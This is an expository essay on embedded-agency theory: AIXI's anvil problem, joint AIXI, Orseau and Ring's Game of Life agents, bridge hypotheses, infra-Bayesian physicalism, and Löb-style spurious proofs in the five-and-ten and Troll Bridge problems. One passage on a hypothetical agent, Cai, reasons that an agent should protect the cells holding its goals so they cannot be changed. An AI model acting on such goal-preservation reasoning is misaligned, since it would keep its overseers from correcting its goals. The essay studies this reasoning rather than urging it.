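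Xia also proposes a scanner that passes over AIXI's own transistors and reports each one's state as a 0 or a 1, giving AIXI data about its memory as well as its surroundings. Rob B accepts that AIXI could learn to predict the scanner's readings perfectly. But the readings would only be more percepts, and the max signs in the formula would not change. AIXI would still plan as though its memory will be intact when it makes later choices, even if it had just predicted that a magnet would wipe the transistors.

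Xia's last reply, which is harder to dismiss, is that AIXI's hypotheses include every computable way of predicting percepts, so they include a program that reasons about brains and anvils just as Rob B does. If that reasoning predicts better, AIXI will come to rely on it. Rob B answers that AIXI would need evidence to prefer this program to simpler ones that agree with it about the past and differ only about what happens after the anvil falls, and this evidence arrives too late. His answer is good for fatal events that AIXI has not yet experienced, but not for damage that it survives and remembers, because the better predictor would then gain weight in the usual way. Even then, AIXI would use the program only to predict percepts and would still choose its actions by the same formula.

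Xia asks whether any agent could do better. Rob B points out that people do not drop anvils on their heads. One reader objected that his children would have done something similar without supervision. But most children eventually learn that their thinking depends on their brains, and AIXI cannot formulate that hypothesis. Rob B suggests replacing AIXI's fixed link between programs and percepts with bridge hypotheses that the agent could revise, but he accepts that nobody had yet shown that this would work better.

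### Putting actions and percepts under one prior

The most direct fix is to have each hypothesis predict the agent's actions as well as its percepts, instead of treating the actions as inputs. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, do this by writing the whole history as one string, a₁e₁a₂e₂…, and applying Solomonoff's prior to all of it. They call the resulting agent *joint AIXI*. Its probability for the next percept is an ordinary conditional probability, given the history and the action just taken.

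As a result, an action becomes evidence about the world. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. Under the first, the agent pulls the left lever with probability 0.9, and a reward arrives whatever it does. Under the second, it pulls left with probability 0.1, and no reward ever arrives. Pulling left raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 0.9, so joint AIXI expects a reward of 0.9 from left and 0.1 from right. Ordinary AIXI expects 0.5 from either, because its choice does not change the hypotheses' probabilities. Wyeth and Hutter therefore describe joint AIXI's beliefs as a kind of evidential decision theory.

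Joint AIXI can also consider a hypothesis in which the box's outputs turn to noise after an anvil falls. But half of the anvil problem remains, because Joint AIXI still plans with alternating max and Σ signs and so assumes that it will choose well after the anvil falls.

The repair also creates a new problem. Joint AIXI chooses its actions by maximising a quantity that no program can compute, so it may have no hypothesis that generates the actions it takes. Realizability then fails again, this time because of the agent's own behaviour. Because they have no useful guarantee about those actions, Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks them.

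### A world that copies the last action

They test joint AIXI in what may be the simplest possible environment. The agent outputs a 0 or a 1, and the environment returns the same digit as the reward. The actions 0, 1, 0, 0 produce the history 00 11 00 00. A child would soon notice that every second digit repeats the one before.

Lattimore and colleagues had studied the same pattern for a different reason. They wanted to know whether Solomonoff's method can learn to label images when no simple program generates the images. They found that it can fail even when every second digit is a copy. For some such sequences, the probability M gives the correct copy repeatedly drops below some fixed level less than 1, however long the sequence continues.

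Wyeth and Hutter apply this to joint AIXI. On such a sequence of actions, the product of the probabilities that joint AIXI gives to the correct percepts tends to 0. For ordinary AIXI, the product stays above a fixed positive bound, about 1/1000 if the copying program has 10 bits, because that program fits whatever the actions are. In joint AIXI, a hypothesis that predicts the percepts perfectly can still lose weight by predicting the actions badly. For example, a hypothesis that combines copying with coin-toss actions loses half its weight in every cycle.

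Because some programs stop printing, M gives the two possible next digits a combined probability of less than 1. Suppose it gives the correct digit 0.6, the wrong digit 0.001, and the end of the data 0.399. Nearly all of M's error is then the probability it gives to the data ending.

*Normalisation* removes this possibility by dividing each digit's probability by the total for both digits. In the example, the correct digit's probability rises from 0.6 to 0.6/0.601, or about 0.998. Lattimore and colleagues prove that the normalised prior eventually predicts every digit that a computable rule fixes, even if an adversary chooses the others. Their proof cuts off each wrong program at its first mistake and shows that the combined weight of the shortened programs becomes negligible. Wyeth and Hutter derive their positive result from this theorem. They show that the normalised version of joint AIXI's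 prior gives the correct next percept a probability that tends to 1, whatever the actions, in any deterministic environment of the kind AIXI considers, as long as the interaction never ends.

One step in the 2011 proof relied on an unpublished result. Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public version of it, and in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) they proved a slightly less general theorem by a different route. They also showed that in the copying world the normalised prior's errors shrink to zero, but their sum can still grow without limit, though slowly, at most roughly as the square of the logarithm of the number of cycles.

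The error in each cycle is the probability not assigned to the correct percept. The worst cases in the copying world compare as follows.

| Prior | Error on the worst sequence of actions |
| --- | --- |
| AIXI's, with actions as inputs | Tends to zero, and the total is finite |
| Joint, not normalised | Need not tend to zero |
| Joint, normalised | Tends to zero, but the total can be infinite |

So in this test, treating the agent's actions as part of the world makes prediction worse. Bauwens and Kuznetsov think the failure in the second row occurs with some universal priors but not all.

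### What joint AIXI would do by itself

None of these theorems shows how joint AIXI would behave if it chose its own actions. No program can generate a sequence that makes it fail, and if the actions came from coin tosses, Solomonoff's theorem would guarantee good predictions with probability 1. But joint AIXI's choices are not coin tosses and may not be computable, so neither fact shows that it would avoid such a sequence. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments.

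Accurate predictions would not guarantee good actions either. In the copying world, the best policy is to output 1 every time. An agent that did so would see an endless run of ones and would soon predict its percepts almost perfectly. An agent that always output 0 would predict its percepts just as well but never earn any reward. To learn that outputting 1 is better, it would have to predict accurately what would follow an action it never takes, and the theorems cover only the actions that occur.

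Random environments are another open problem, and Wyeth and Hutter think their positive result is unlikely to extend to them. Ordinary AIXI does learn the probabilities in such environments for the actions it takes, and they conclude that Hutter originally had good reason to keep actions out of the prior.

Other proposals change the agent or its hypotheses more drastically. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses reflective oracles, which let an agent belong to the same class as the worlds it considers. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) applies these oracles to Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own policy as well as its environment. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring go furthest in their most extreme model, where the agent has no tape of its own and is only a collection of bits on the environment's tape.

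## An agent made of cells in a simulated world

None of the worlds AIXI considers contains AIXI. The opposite approach is to start with a complete world and make the agent one part of it. John Conway's Game of Life, published in 1970, is a convenient world for this. It is an endless grid of square cells, each either live or dead, which all update at once in each step. A live cell with two or three live cells among its eight neighbours stays alive. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life. Every other cell is dead at the next step.

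Under these rules, a two-by-two block of live cells never changes unless something disturbs it, because each of its cells has three live neighbours. A *glider*, a pattern of five live cells, moves one cell diagonally every four steps and can destroy a block it hits. Larger patterns can work as computers, and the grid can carry out any computation. In principle, a big enough pattern could therefore reason about the grid it is part of.

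Suppose a square block of cells is an agent. It contains a small pattern, its "heart", which stray gliders can destroy. A designer who cares about the heart will ask which starting pattern for the block would protect it best. The agent, if it can reason, has to work out which cells on the grid it is made of.

### From a limited program to a pattern of cells

The heart and the gliders come from *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), in which Orseau and Ring take up the designer's question and build on two earlier measures of intelligence. Shane Legg scored an agent by the reward it can expect across all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. AIXI gets the highest score, but a machine built to that specification would calculate forever and never act. Stuart Russell instead asked for the best program that a given computer can run in the time available.

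Combining the two gives a self-modifying agent with limited resources. In each cycle it receives the latest observation and has a fixed number of computing steps and a fixed amount of memory to produce an action and the program it will run in the next cycle. If it runs out of time or memory, default values are used instead. The new program may be the old one with the latest observation written into it, which is how the agent remembers anything. The best agent of this kind chooses both good actions and good successors. However, nothing in the world can change its code.

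Orseau and Ring then move the code and the memory into the world. The agent now only proposes its next program, and the world returns the program that will run, which may be the proposed one, a damaged version or a different one. On the grid, a glider might flip a few cells that store the agent's plans. The agent can at least consider this possibility, whereas AIXI cannot represent a change in how it chooses.

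If a world contains the agent's code, rewards can also depend on that code. For every agent, there is a world that gives that agent a reward of 0 in every cycle and gives all other agents a reward of 1. For example, a trap could compare each pattern with a stored blueprint and fire gliders only if they match. A program that behaved identically but was written differently could escape. So no agent does as well as every other agent in all worlds, even in the long run. Clues about the right action would not help, unlike in Hutter's example of heaven and hell, because the penalty is for being that particular agent. A designer can still rank agents by their average score, but the ranking will depend on how the worlds are weighted.

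At this stage, a separate, infinitely fast machine still runs the agent's program. In the last step, Orseau and Ring remove that machine, so the simulated world itself does the computing. The agent no longer needs its own time limit, because the rules of the grid determine how much a pattern can calculate before the next glider arrives. The agent can also alter the hardware it runs on, for example by building itself more memory.

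### The designer's formula

Actions, observations and programs are now all just states of cells, so one symbol covers them. Let π₁ be the starting pattern and πₜ the state of the agent's part of the grid at step t. The best starting pattern is

π* = arg max(π₁) V(π₁)

where π₁ ranges over the patterns of at most l bits, and the value of any history is

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ(πₜ) ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

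Here ρ is the probability that the world produces πₜ next. The utility u, between 0 and 1, measures how good the history has been so far. γₜ is the importance of step t, and the γs add up to 1. The V on the right is the same quantity one step later, so the formula adds up the weighted utilities along every possible future. Without the limit of l bits, the best starting pattern might be infinitely long. The limit applies only at the start, so the agent may grow later.

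For the heart, u is 1 while the heart is intact and 0 afterwards. The rules of Life are deterministic, so the probabilities come from the designer's ignorance of the cells outside the square. Suppose the next 100 steps matter equally and later steps don't matter. If an unprotected heart has a 0.9 chance of surviving each step, its value is about 0.09, because it lasts nine steps on average. A seven-cell pattern called the eater can absorb a glider and return to its original shape. If a ring of eaters raised the chance to 0.99 per step, the value would be about 0.63. A square of ten by ten cells has 2¹⁰⁰ possible starting patterns, and the formula ranks all of them by value.

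The winning pattern doesn't need to represent hearts or gliders, because the utility function is part of the designer's calculation and may appear nowhere in the agent. Orseau and Ring avoid the puzzles of self-reference by scoring every pattern on its results, so the best pattern will reason about itself only as far as that raises its score. The formula also doesn't need a fixed border around the agent. Once the pattern starts interacting with its surroundings, πₜ just describes part of the grid. The heart could drift out of its original square, or the designer could decide to value the number of live cells in the entire world.

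### Who does the choosing?

The designer is in the same position as Alexei, the video game player. The designer has a function from starting patterns to scores and picks the pattern with the highest score. The pattern itself has no such function. Demski and Garrabrant point out that arg max, the simplest model of choice, needs a function from actions to results, whereas Emmy, like the pattern, only has a world with herself in it. Alexei can poke his universe, but "Emmy is the universe poking itself." They ask how to formalise choice in her case, which a ranking of starting patterns does not do.

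Orseau and Ring accept most of this. They write that only the processes that set up the initial program, such as its programmers, exercise "genuine choice". They add that the programmers are part of the world too, so their decision also results from the world's initial conditions. Their position is consistent, but it means the formula identifies good agents without giving either the pattern or the programmer a way to decide.

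A second problem is where ρ comes from. Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight" into it, since it amounts to the universe we live in. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that the framework gives no method for calculating ρ from observations, and concludes that the framework cannot be the basis of a solution. This is slightly too harsh, because Orseau and Ring suggest a universal prior, like Solomonoff's, adjusted for whatever the designers know. But the designer chooses the pattern only once, at the start. The pattern must do any later learning itself, and the formula does not describe how it should.

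Wyeth and Hutter think the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. For example, a simple block in a corner that no glider ever reaches would get a perfect score for doing nothing. A general theory would need to assume enough about the world for learning and planning to make a difference.

### A region with limited capacity

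*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* makes two such assumptions. The world is *universal*, meaning that it can carry out any computation, and *local*, meaning that each cell changes by the same rule and responds only to a small neighbourhood. Life has both properties. A cell's state one step ahead depends on a three-by-three square of cells, its state two steps ahead on a five-by-five square, and its state k steps ahead on a square of (2k + 1)² cells. Anything outside a finite region can therefore affect it only through its border, which gets thicker the further ahead one looks.

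In this theory, an agent is a region in which some cells hold its internal state and others carry its inputs and outputs. If the inputs include everything that could reach the internal cells in the time considered, the region is mathematically equivalent to an agent separate from a partly hidden environment. A model that separates the agent from its environment can therefore accurately describe an agent that is part of the world.

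Being part of the grid still limits the agent. A region with n internal cells has at most 2ⁿ internal states, while the grid around it is endless, so there are patterns of input and output that the region cannot produce. This remains true however many cells are added, although a larger region can produce more patterns. Orseau and Ring's formula also covers small agents, but they did not study how an agent should learn when it lacks the capacity to learn everything.

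The 2025 work proposes that such an agent should seek *interactivity*. Write K(x) for the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and K(x | y) for the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y. Then

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

If the agent's next thousand steps take 500 bits to describe from scratch but only 100 bits given its past, its interactivity is 400 bits. Repetitive behaviour scores low because it takes few bits to describe even without the past. Random behaviour also scores low, because knowing the past doesn't shorten the description. An agent's highest possible score depends on its capacity.

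No program can compute K in general, so in practice the researchers use as the score the difference between the prediction errors of a predictor frozen in its present state and those of one that keeps learning. They prove that an agent that stops learning is suboptimal by this measure. Its two sets of errors are equal, so its score is zero. They also tested neural networks that observed only their own actions. Deep networks with nonlinear units failed to sustain their scores, while deep linear networks succeeded and did better with more layers.

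Whether an agent in a big world must never stop learning depends on its purpose. A ring of eaters, for example, may protect a heart for a long time without learning anything. The theory also treats the agent as a fixed set of cells, so if the heart drifted away, the agent would stay where it was. Someone outside the grid has to draw the agent's border, which a pattern on the grid would have to find for itself.

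### Which cells am I?

Suppose the pattern can reason, knows the rules of Life, and has a map showing the state of every cell. Like Lewis's two gods, it may still not know which thing on the map it is. This matters for learning as well as self-knowledge, because the pattern can conclude nothing about the grid from an input of 1 until it has some idea which cell the 1 came from.

Rob Bensinger, who wrote the dialogue about AIXI and the anvil, calls this kind of learning, in which the reasoner treats itself as one physical process among others, *naturalized induction*. He proposes that each of the reasoner's hypotheses should combine a description of a physical world with a *bridge hypothesis*, a rule that matches physical events in that world to the reasoner's experiences or inputs. A simple bridge hypothesis would be "my input is 1 whenever the cell in row 12, column 40 is live". The pattern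 should revise both the description and the bridge hypothesis as evidence comes in.

The pattern also needs a prior over these pairs, and that prior has to depend on the combined complexity of both parts. Suppose the pattern has received 1,000 bits of input with no obvious regularity, and three hypotheses fit them all. The lengths below are invented to show what can go wrong.

| Physics | Bridge | Bits for physics | Bits for bridge | Total |
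| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Life, with gliders arriving from outside | Reads one cell of the pattern | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| An empty grid | Lists every input so far | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| A world made to display the inputs in its corner cell | Reads the corner cell | 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 |

The empty grid would rank first by a wide margin if only the simplicity of the physics counted, because the bridge could explain all the data, and the world with the display would rank first if only the simplicity of the bridge counted. Both hypotheses just store the past and give no guidance about the next input. With a weight of 2^(−total), the first hypothesis gets 2⁶⁶⁰ times as much weight as either of them.

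For predicting inputs, AIXI largely does this already, because a program's length includes both the part that simulates a world and the part that reads percepts from it. But AIXI's programs only connect a world to a stream of percepts, while the bridges in Bensinger's proposal can cover more. A pattern could have hypotheses about which of its cells store its memories, which produce its actions and which hold its goals. It could also hypothesize that it would have no experiences after certain physical changes.

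### When the sensors change

Bensinger illustrates the idea with Cai, an imaginary reasoner that is part of a grid of coloured tiles. Cai might have a sensor on its left side and a motor on its right. If it has learned that its experiences depend on the sensor, it can work out that damage to the sensor would make its beliefs less accurate and therefore its actions less useful, so it should protect the sensor. It can reach this conclusion without being programmed to fear each particular danger. The same reasoning would give it a reason to protect the tiles that hold its goals, because with different goals it would no longer work towards its present ones.

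All this depends on having the right bridge, and several different bridges may fit everything the pattern has experienced so far. Suppose that cell A has always fed its input, and that someone is about to disconnect A and wire in cell B instead. Here are two bridges:

- "My input is the state of cell A."
- "My input is the state of whichever cell connects to my memory."

The two bridges agree about the whole past, but after the change the first predicts that the pattern will go on seeing A, and the second predicts that it will see B. If the pattern survives and remembers, its next few inputs will show which is right. But if it must decide beforehand whether to allow the change, only its prior can distinguish them. A prior that favoured short rules about fixed positions could make it wrongly confident in the first bridge. If the change is fatal, as with AIXI's anvil, no later evidence will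 correct the mistake.

New kinds of input are harder still to handle. Bensinger imagines an alteration that would make Cai perceive its surroundings as smells rather than colours. A rule that translates tiles into colours does not cover smells. One option is to treat the altered Cai as a successor with a different input format, which raises the question of whether the present Cai should trust it. Another is to let the reasoner count any event in its memory as an observation. When Bensinger wrote, nobody had fully worked out either option, and he called it an open problem even to state formally how bridge hypotheses should work.

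A reader of his essays proposed doing without bridges to experiences. Facts about computation have physical consequences: since Fermat's Last Theorem is true, no working computer that searches for a counterexample will ever find one. An agent's decision is also a fact about computation, because it is what the agent's program outputs on a given input. The agent could therefore consider what would follow, anywhere in the world, from each output its program might give. This changes the difficulty but doesn't remove it, because the agent still needs to recognise which physical processes are running its program.

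### Finding oneself among the running programs

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, is a theory of how to do this. It is motivated by a problem with hypotheses that include a bridge to the agent's inputs. Such a hypothesis needs only a few more bits to make the laws of physics depend on those inputs. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) gives the example of an agent that takes seriously the idea that a constant of nature will double if every pixel of its camera shows the same colour. An agent that is a pattern on the grid might similarly suspect that the rules of Life will change if all its inputs are 0 for a while. Such a law would be very complicated to describe in terms of cells, without any special mention of the agent.

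The first part of the theory is a way to reason when the true world may not be among one's hypotheses. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), an interview on an AI safety research podcast, Kosoy says that she and her colleagues devised infra-Bayesianism to deal with this failure of realizability. An infra-Bayesian agent replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them and chooses the act whose worst expected loss over the set is smallest. For example, if the chance of a glider hitting the heart is between 0.1 and 0.5, losing the heart is a loss of 1, and building a completely reliable shield is a loss of 0.3, then the worst expected loss is 0.5 without the shield and 0.3 with it, so the agent builds the shield. An ordinary Bayesian agent that put the chance at exactly 0.2 would not build it, because its expected loss without the shield would be only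 0.2.

The next ingredient is a joint belief about physics and computation, which covers the history of the grid and the output of every program that matters, including the agent's own. The agent is initially uncertain about these outputs, but it has beliefs about how they are connected to the grid's history. For example, the cells beside the heart may end up in one state if the agent's program outputs "block" and in another if it outputs "wait".

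From these beliefs the agent works out which programs are running. Roughly, a program is running if its output could not be different without the physical history being different too. If nothing in the history of the universe depended on whether 7 × 9 was 63 or 42, then nobody ever multiplied 7 by 9, even in their head. The theory represents this with the set α of all combinations of program outputs that the physical facts allow. A program is running if every combination in α gives the same output for it.

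The connection can also be partial. Suppose a cell will be live with probability 0.8 if program G outputs 1, and with probability 0.3 if G outputs 0. The two distributions overlap by half. Whichever output G gives, the cell is live with probability 0.3 and dead with probability 0.2. In the remaining 0.5 of the probability, the cell's state reveals G's output. Under the theory, G is therefore running with a probability of at least 0.5.

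A mathematical operation called the *bridge transform* performs this step for any joint belief. It keeps a combination of program outputs, physical history and α only if the original belief would still allow the same physical history with any other program outputs in α. Suppose a hypothesis implies that the grid would look different if G's output changed. The transform then rules out combinations in which G is not running, because changing G's output without changing the grid would contradict the hypothesis.

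This explains why the theory needs sets of probabilities. If the agent were certain what 2 + 2 is, α could never contain a different answer, and "2 + 2" would count as running everywhere. The same goes for the agent's own program, since an agent certain of its program's output could not ask what depends on that output.

The agent can now find itself by checking on which inputs its own source code is running. It knows this code, which it can obtain by the quine trick. It needs no coordinates, and it may find no copies of itself in the world, one copy, or many. The agent also does not assume that it exists. Hypotheses on which its code is more likely to be running have more influence on its choices, so it can count a theory's explanation of its existence in that theory's favour.

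The agent chooses among *policies*, rules that assign an action to every history of inputs. For each policy, it keeps only the possibilities in which its program acts according to that policy and finds the worst expected loss among them. It then picks the policy for which this loss is smallest. It holds itself responsible only for outputs that follow a genuine history, one in which its program actually produced all the earlier actions. Otherwise it would also be responsible for the outputs of copies that somebody had set up with false memories. The theory thus gives an agent inside the world options to optimise over, whereas Orseau and Ring's formula gave them only to the designer.

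The agent's losses depend on which programs are running and what they output, so it can care about gliders, for example, without caring what its world is made of. A stretch of Life's history counts as real if the universe runs the computation that produces it, whether on a computer or in some other way. If the agent discovered that its cells were made of smaller cells, it would not need to redefine what it valued. This approach depends on a contentious view of value, in which two exact copies of a computation count no more than one and a physical process matters only through the computations it carries out.

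### Why more computation could never be worse

Kosoy and Appel pointed out an odd consequence of their original theory. Nobody can rule out that some unobserved detail of the world is running a given program, so the bridge transform always allows that any program might be running. Because the agent prepares for the worst case, it behaves as though running an additional program can never make things worse. This *monotonicity principle* makes the destruction of everything the worst possible outcome.

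Suppose program S simulates a person who is suffering and program C simulates a person who is content. The agent loses 10 if S is running and 1 if C is not running, and it can either start both programs or refuse. If it refuses, the worst case is that S is already running somewhere unseen and C is not, for a loss of 11. Starting both loses only the 10 for S, so the agent starts both.

*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* gives a harsher example, in which the agent creates a person and tortures them for a hundred years so that a child can have an ice cream. In effect, the agent assumes that the insides of quarks are already full of copies of that torture but contain no ice creams. The essay contrasts this with a Bayesian, who might also believe in an enormous universe but would have no reason to expect more copies of the torture than of the ice cream. The argument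 requires that each additional exact copy of a bad experience adds less badness than the one before. Infra-Bayesian physicalism takes an extreme version of this assumption, in which additional copies add nothing.

The essay presents the result as evidence of a serious weakness in infra-Bayesianism as a whole. Kosoy replied in the comments that the result follows only if the agent's uncertainty allows for anything to be running somewhere. She had included that assumption because it made hypotheses behave well when an agent moves to a more detailed description of the world. She conjectured that this was important for learning, but did not know whether it was necessary. Her reply answers the criticism of infra-Bayesianism in general, but not of the original physicalist theory.

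Kosoy and Appel also considered that human beings may not be perfect physicalists, or that one could accept the principle and its consequences. They suggested that an AI following the principle might do little harm in practice, since it would rarely have to choose between total destruction and something worse. But that would only be a reason to hope the flaw never matters, and many people think that some lives or worlds would be worse than nothing.

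### A more conservative bridge

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* proposes a fix, the *conservative* bridge transform, which assumes, roughly, that a program is not running unless the agent's beliefs about physics contain some reason why it must be. Formally, the transform starts from only the possibilities in which α is as large as the original transform permits. The choice of whether to start S and C or refuse then comes out differently.

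| Bridge transform | Worst loss from refusing | Worst loss from starting both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 11 | 10 |
| Conservative | 1 | 10 |

With the conservative transform, the agent refuses. It can now regard some computations as worse than nothing. A selfish agent with several copies is also no longer limited to caring about only the best-off copy, as it was in the original theory.

The new version keeps some useful restrictions on what an agent can believe. An agent still cannot be sure of a program's exact output in a world where nothing runs that program. And if program P's output determines whether program Q runs, then P must be running too, at least in part.

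However, the repair gives up a property that the original transform had. Learning more about the world should only rule possibilities out, but under the conservative transform it can also add new ones. For example, in a world with a single physical state and one program whose output is either 1 or 2, an agent that knows nothing about the output concludes that physics has no connection with the program, so the program is not running. If the agent then learns that the output is 1, α shrinks to a single combination and the program counts as running, which the agent had previously ruled out. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar fix in the original theory and expected it to interfere with learning.

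Whether it does is still unknown, because the theory has no account of learning yet. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls this the biggest gap. The theory still lacks a proof that a physicalist agent would, with experience, come to do nearly as well as if it had known the truth from the start. Such a proof would need assumptions about the agent's body, for example that its memory stays uncorrupted. A pattern on the grid could use the theory to represent the possibility that a glider will scramble its memory cells, but no theorem would guarantee that it could still learn afterwards.

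## Choosing between $5 and $10 when one can prove one's own choice

An agent that follows Kosoy and Appel's theory has to stay uncertain about its own program's output. An agent that can reason about its own source code may lose that uncertainty before it chooses, and can then get even a trivial choice wrong. In the *five-and-ten problem*, an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about how much money it gets.

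Suppose an agent using the evidential formula is already certain that it will take the $5. The conditional probability of gaining $10 given that it takes the $10 is then 0/0, so the value of taking the $10 is undefined, while the value of taking the $5 is 5. If the program skips options with undefined values, the agent takes the $5, which makes its certainty correct. "I will take the $5" and "I will take the $10" are therefore both fixed points, and nothing in the formula steers the agent towards the better one.

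Standard Bayesian theory makes such certainty hard to avoid, because it assigns probability 1 to every logical truth. A program's output follows logically from its code, so an ideal Bayesian that knows its own code also knows its own choice.

### A proof that taking the $10 pays nothing

An agent can avoid dividing by zero by looking for proofs about what each act leads to, instead of using conditional probabilities. The world and the agent can then be two short programs that refer to each other, by the same trick that lets a quine print itself. The world, U, pays whatever the agent, A, takes:

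```
U():  if A() = 10, return 10
      if A() = 5, return 5
```

The agent searches for a proof that the $5 pays more, and otherwise takes the $10:

```
A():  search all proofs up to some great length for a sentence
        "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
      if one turns up with x greater than y, return 5
      otherwise, return 10
```

If the search is long enough, this agent always takes the $5, even though the $10 pays more. This follows from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955.

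Let the agent's proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers, and write □P for "PA proves P". One might expect PA to prove □P → P for every sentence P, since this only means that P is true if PA proves it. Löb showed that PA can prove this only for sentences that it proves anyway. If PA proves that a proof of P would make P true, then PA proves P:

□(□P → P) → □P

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself and means "if PA proves L, then P".

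1. Suppose PA proves L. Then PA proves □L → P, because that is what L means.
2. PA can check its own proof of L, so it also proves □L, and therefore P. This shows that □L → □P.
3. By assumption □P → P, so □L → P.
4. But □L → P is L itself. PA can carry out all these steps, so it has now proved L.
5. It therefore proves □L as well, and P follows.

Now let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0".

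1. Suppose PA proves P.
2. The agent's search finds the proof. Here x is 5 and y is 0, so the agent returns 5.
3. The world then returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. "A() = 10" is false, which makes the second half of P true.
5. So if PA proves P, then P is true. PA can establish this by examining the two programs.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

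(Step 2 assumes that the proof is short enough for the search to reach. Andrew Critch has worked out a version of Löb's theorem for searches with a limit.)

Step 4 relies on the meaning of "if" in logic, where "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false, whatever Y is. For an agent that takes the $5, "if it takes the $10, it gets $0" and "if it takes the $10, it gets $10" are therefore both true. Logicians who study such agents call the first sentence a *spurious counterfactual*. The agent uses it to predict what it would get by taking the $10, but the sentence is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10.

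The error persists because the sentence PA proves is true, so more thinking can't refute it. The agent also never takes the $10, so it never sees what would happen if it did. A person who knows she will take the $10 may have an equally absurd idea of the alternative, such as "I'd have to be blind to take the $5", but the idea is harmless because she takes the better bill anyway.

Checking that a proof is valid doesn't protect an agent either. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that receives a proof from outside, checks it, and acts on it. A malicious supplier can make this agent choose the worse action by giving it a valid proof. The paper credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem.

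### Short proofs, faulty hardware and exploration

The program above is slightly biased towards the $5, because only a proof in favour of the $5 affects it. A fairer agent would start with the shortest proofs and take whichever bill the first suitable proof favours. This agent takes the $10, since it is very easy to prove from U's code that 5 pays 5 and 10 pays 10. But suppose U is replaced with a program that pays exactly the same and is much harder to analyse. That proof becomes longer, because it must establish what the new program pays for a 10. The spurious proof doesn't need that step, so it may now be the shortest.

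Others suggest that a real agent is never certain of its own act, because it may know its code perfectly but cannot know its hardware perfectly. A little doubt often doesn't solve the problem, since an agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go wrong in the usual way when it reasons about the case where it does.

An agent's doubt about its hardware can also produce bad forecasts. For example, an agent might always take the left path unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits, in which case it may go right. The left path is worth 5 and the right path 10 to a healthy agent, but a damaged agent goes on to do so much harm that it ends up with −100. Only damaged agents go right, so the expected value given going right is −100, even if such damage happens once in a billion years. This calculation involves no division by zero. Because of it, the agent keeps going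 left, so it remains true that only damaged agents go right.

*Random exploration* deals with this case. The agent tries each act occasionally, perhaps once in a hundred rounds, and bases its expectations on what happens. It would soon learn that a healthy agent gets 10 from the right path. It must not be able to predict when it will explore, because otherwise it could treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing about the others. One way to ensure this is to have it switch to a different act whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do.

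However, an act can have different consequences when it is unpredictable. Suppose an exploring agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer wants a guard who would not steal even if nobody would notice. A single random theft might well benefit the agent, since the interviewer cannot foresee it and may see no point in punishing a one-off lapse. An agent that learned from such thefts would conclude that stealing is worthwhile. If it then adopted stealing as its normal policy, the interviewer would see this in the code and reject the agent.

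The *chicken rule* is meant to block spurious proofs by making the agent immediately take any action it proves it will not take. Suppose PA proves that taking the $10 pays nothing. From U's code, PA also proves that taking the $10 pays $10, so it proves that the agent does not take the $10. The rule then makes the agent take the $10, which pays $10. A proof of the spurious sentence would now make the sentence false, so the argument from Löb's theorem no longer works. The agent behaves like the device that defies predictions, except that it defies its own predictions. As long as PA is consistent, it never proves which bill the agent will leave.

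### The troll under the bridge

The chicken rule fails in a problem from Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge or take a worse route through a stream. A troll under the bridge will blow it up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", which in the first version means that the agent's logic, PA, is inconsistent.

| What happens | Payoff |
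| --- | --- |
| The agent crosses and PA is consistent | +10 |
| The agent takes the stream | 0 |
| The agent crosses and PA is inconsistent | −10 |

The agent chooses the act with the highest payoff it can prove. It takes the $10 in the five-and-ten problem. In the bridge problem, the bridge is safe if Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, as almost all mathematicians believe. Let Q be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10".

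1. Suppose PA proves Q, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it has proved a payoff for crossing that is better than −10.
3. Crossing cannot have two different payoffs, so PA proves that the agent does not cross. But PA can also check the search that led the agent to cross, so it proves that the agent does cross. PA is therefore inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
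5. So if PA proves Q, then Q is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves Q.

Since PA also proves that the stream pays 0, the agent stays off the bridge.

One reader objected that Demski's own wording applies Löb's theorem while assuming that the agent crosses. The theorem does not allow this, because it turns a proof of □C → C into a proof of C but does not establish (□C → C) → C. *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* shows that if it did, every statement without a proof would be true, including 2 = 1. The objection does not apply to the steps above, because the assumption that the agent crosses is part of Q before Löb's theorem is applied.

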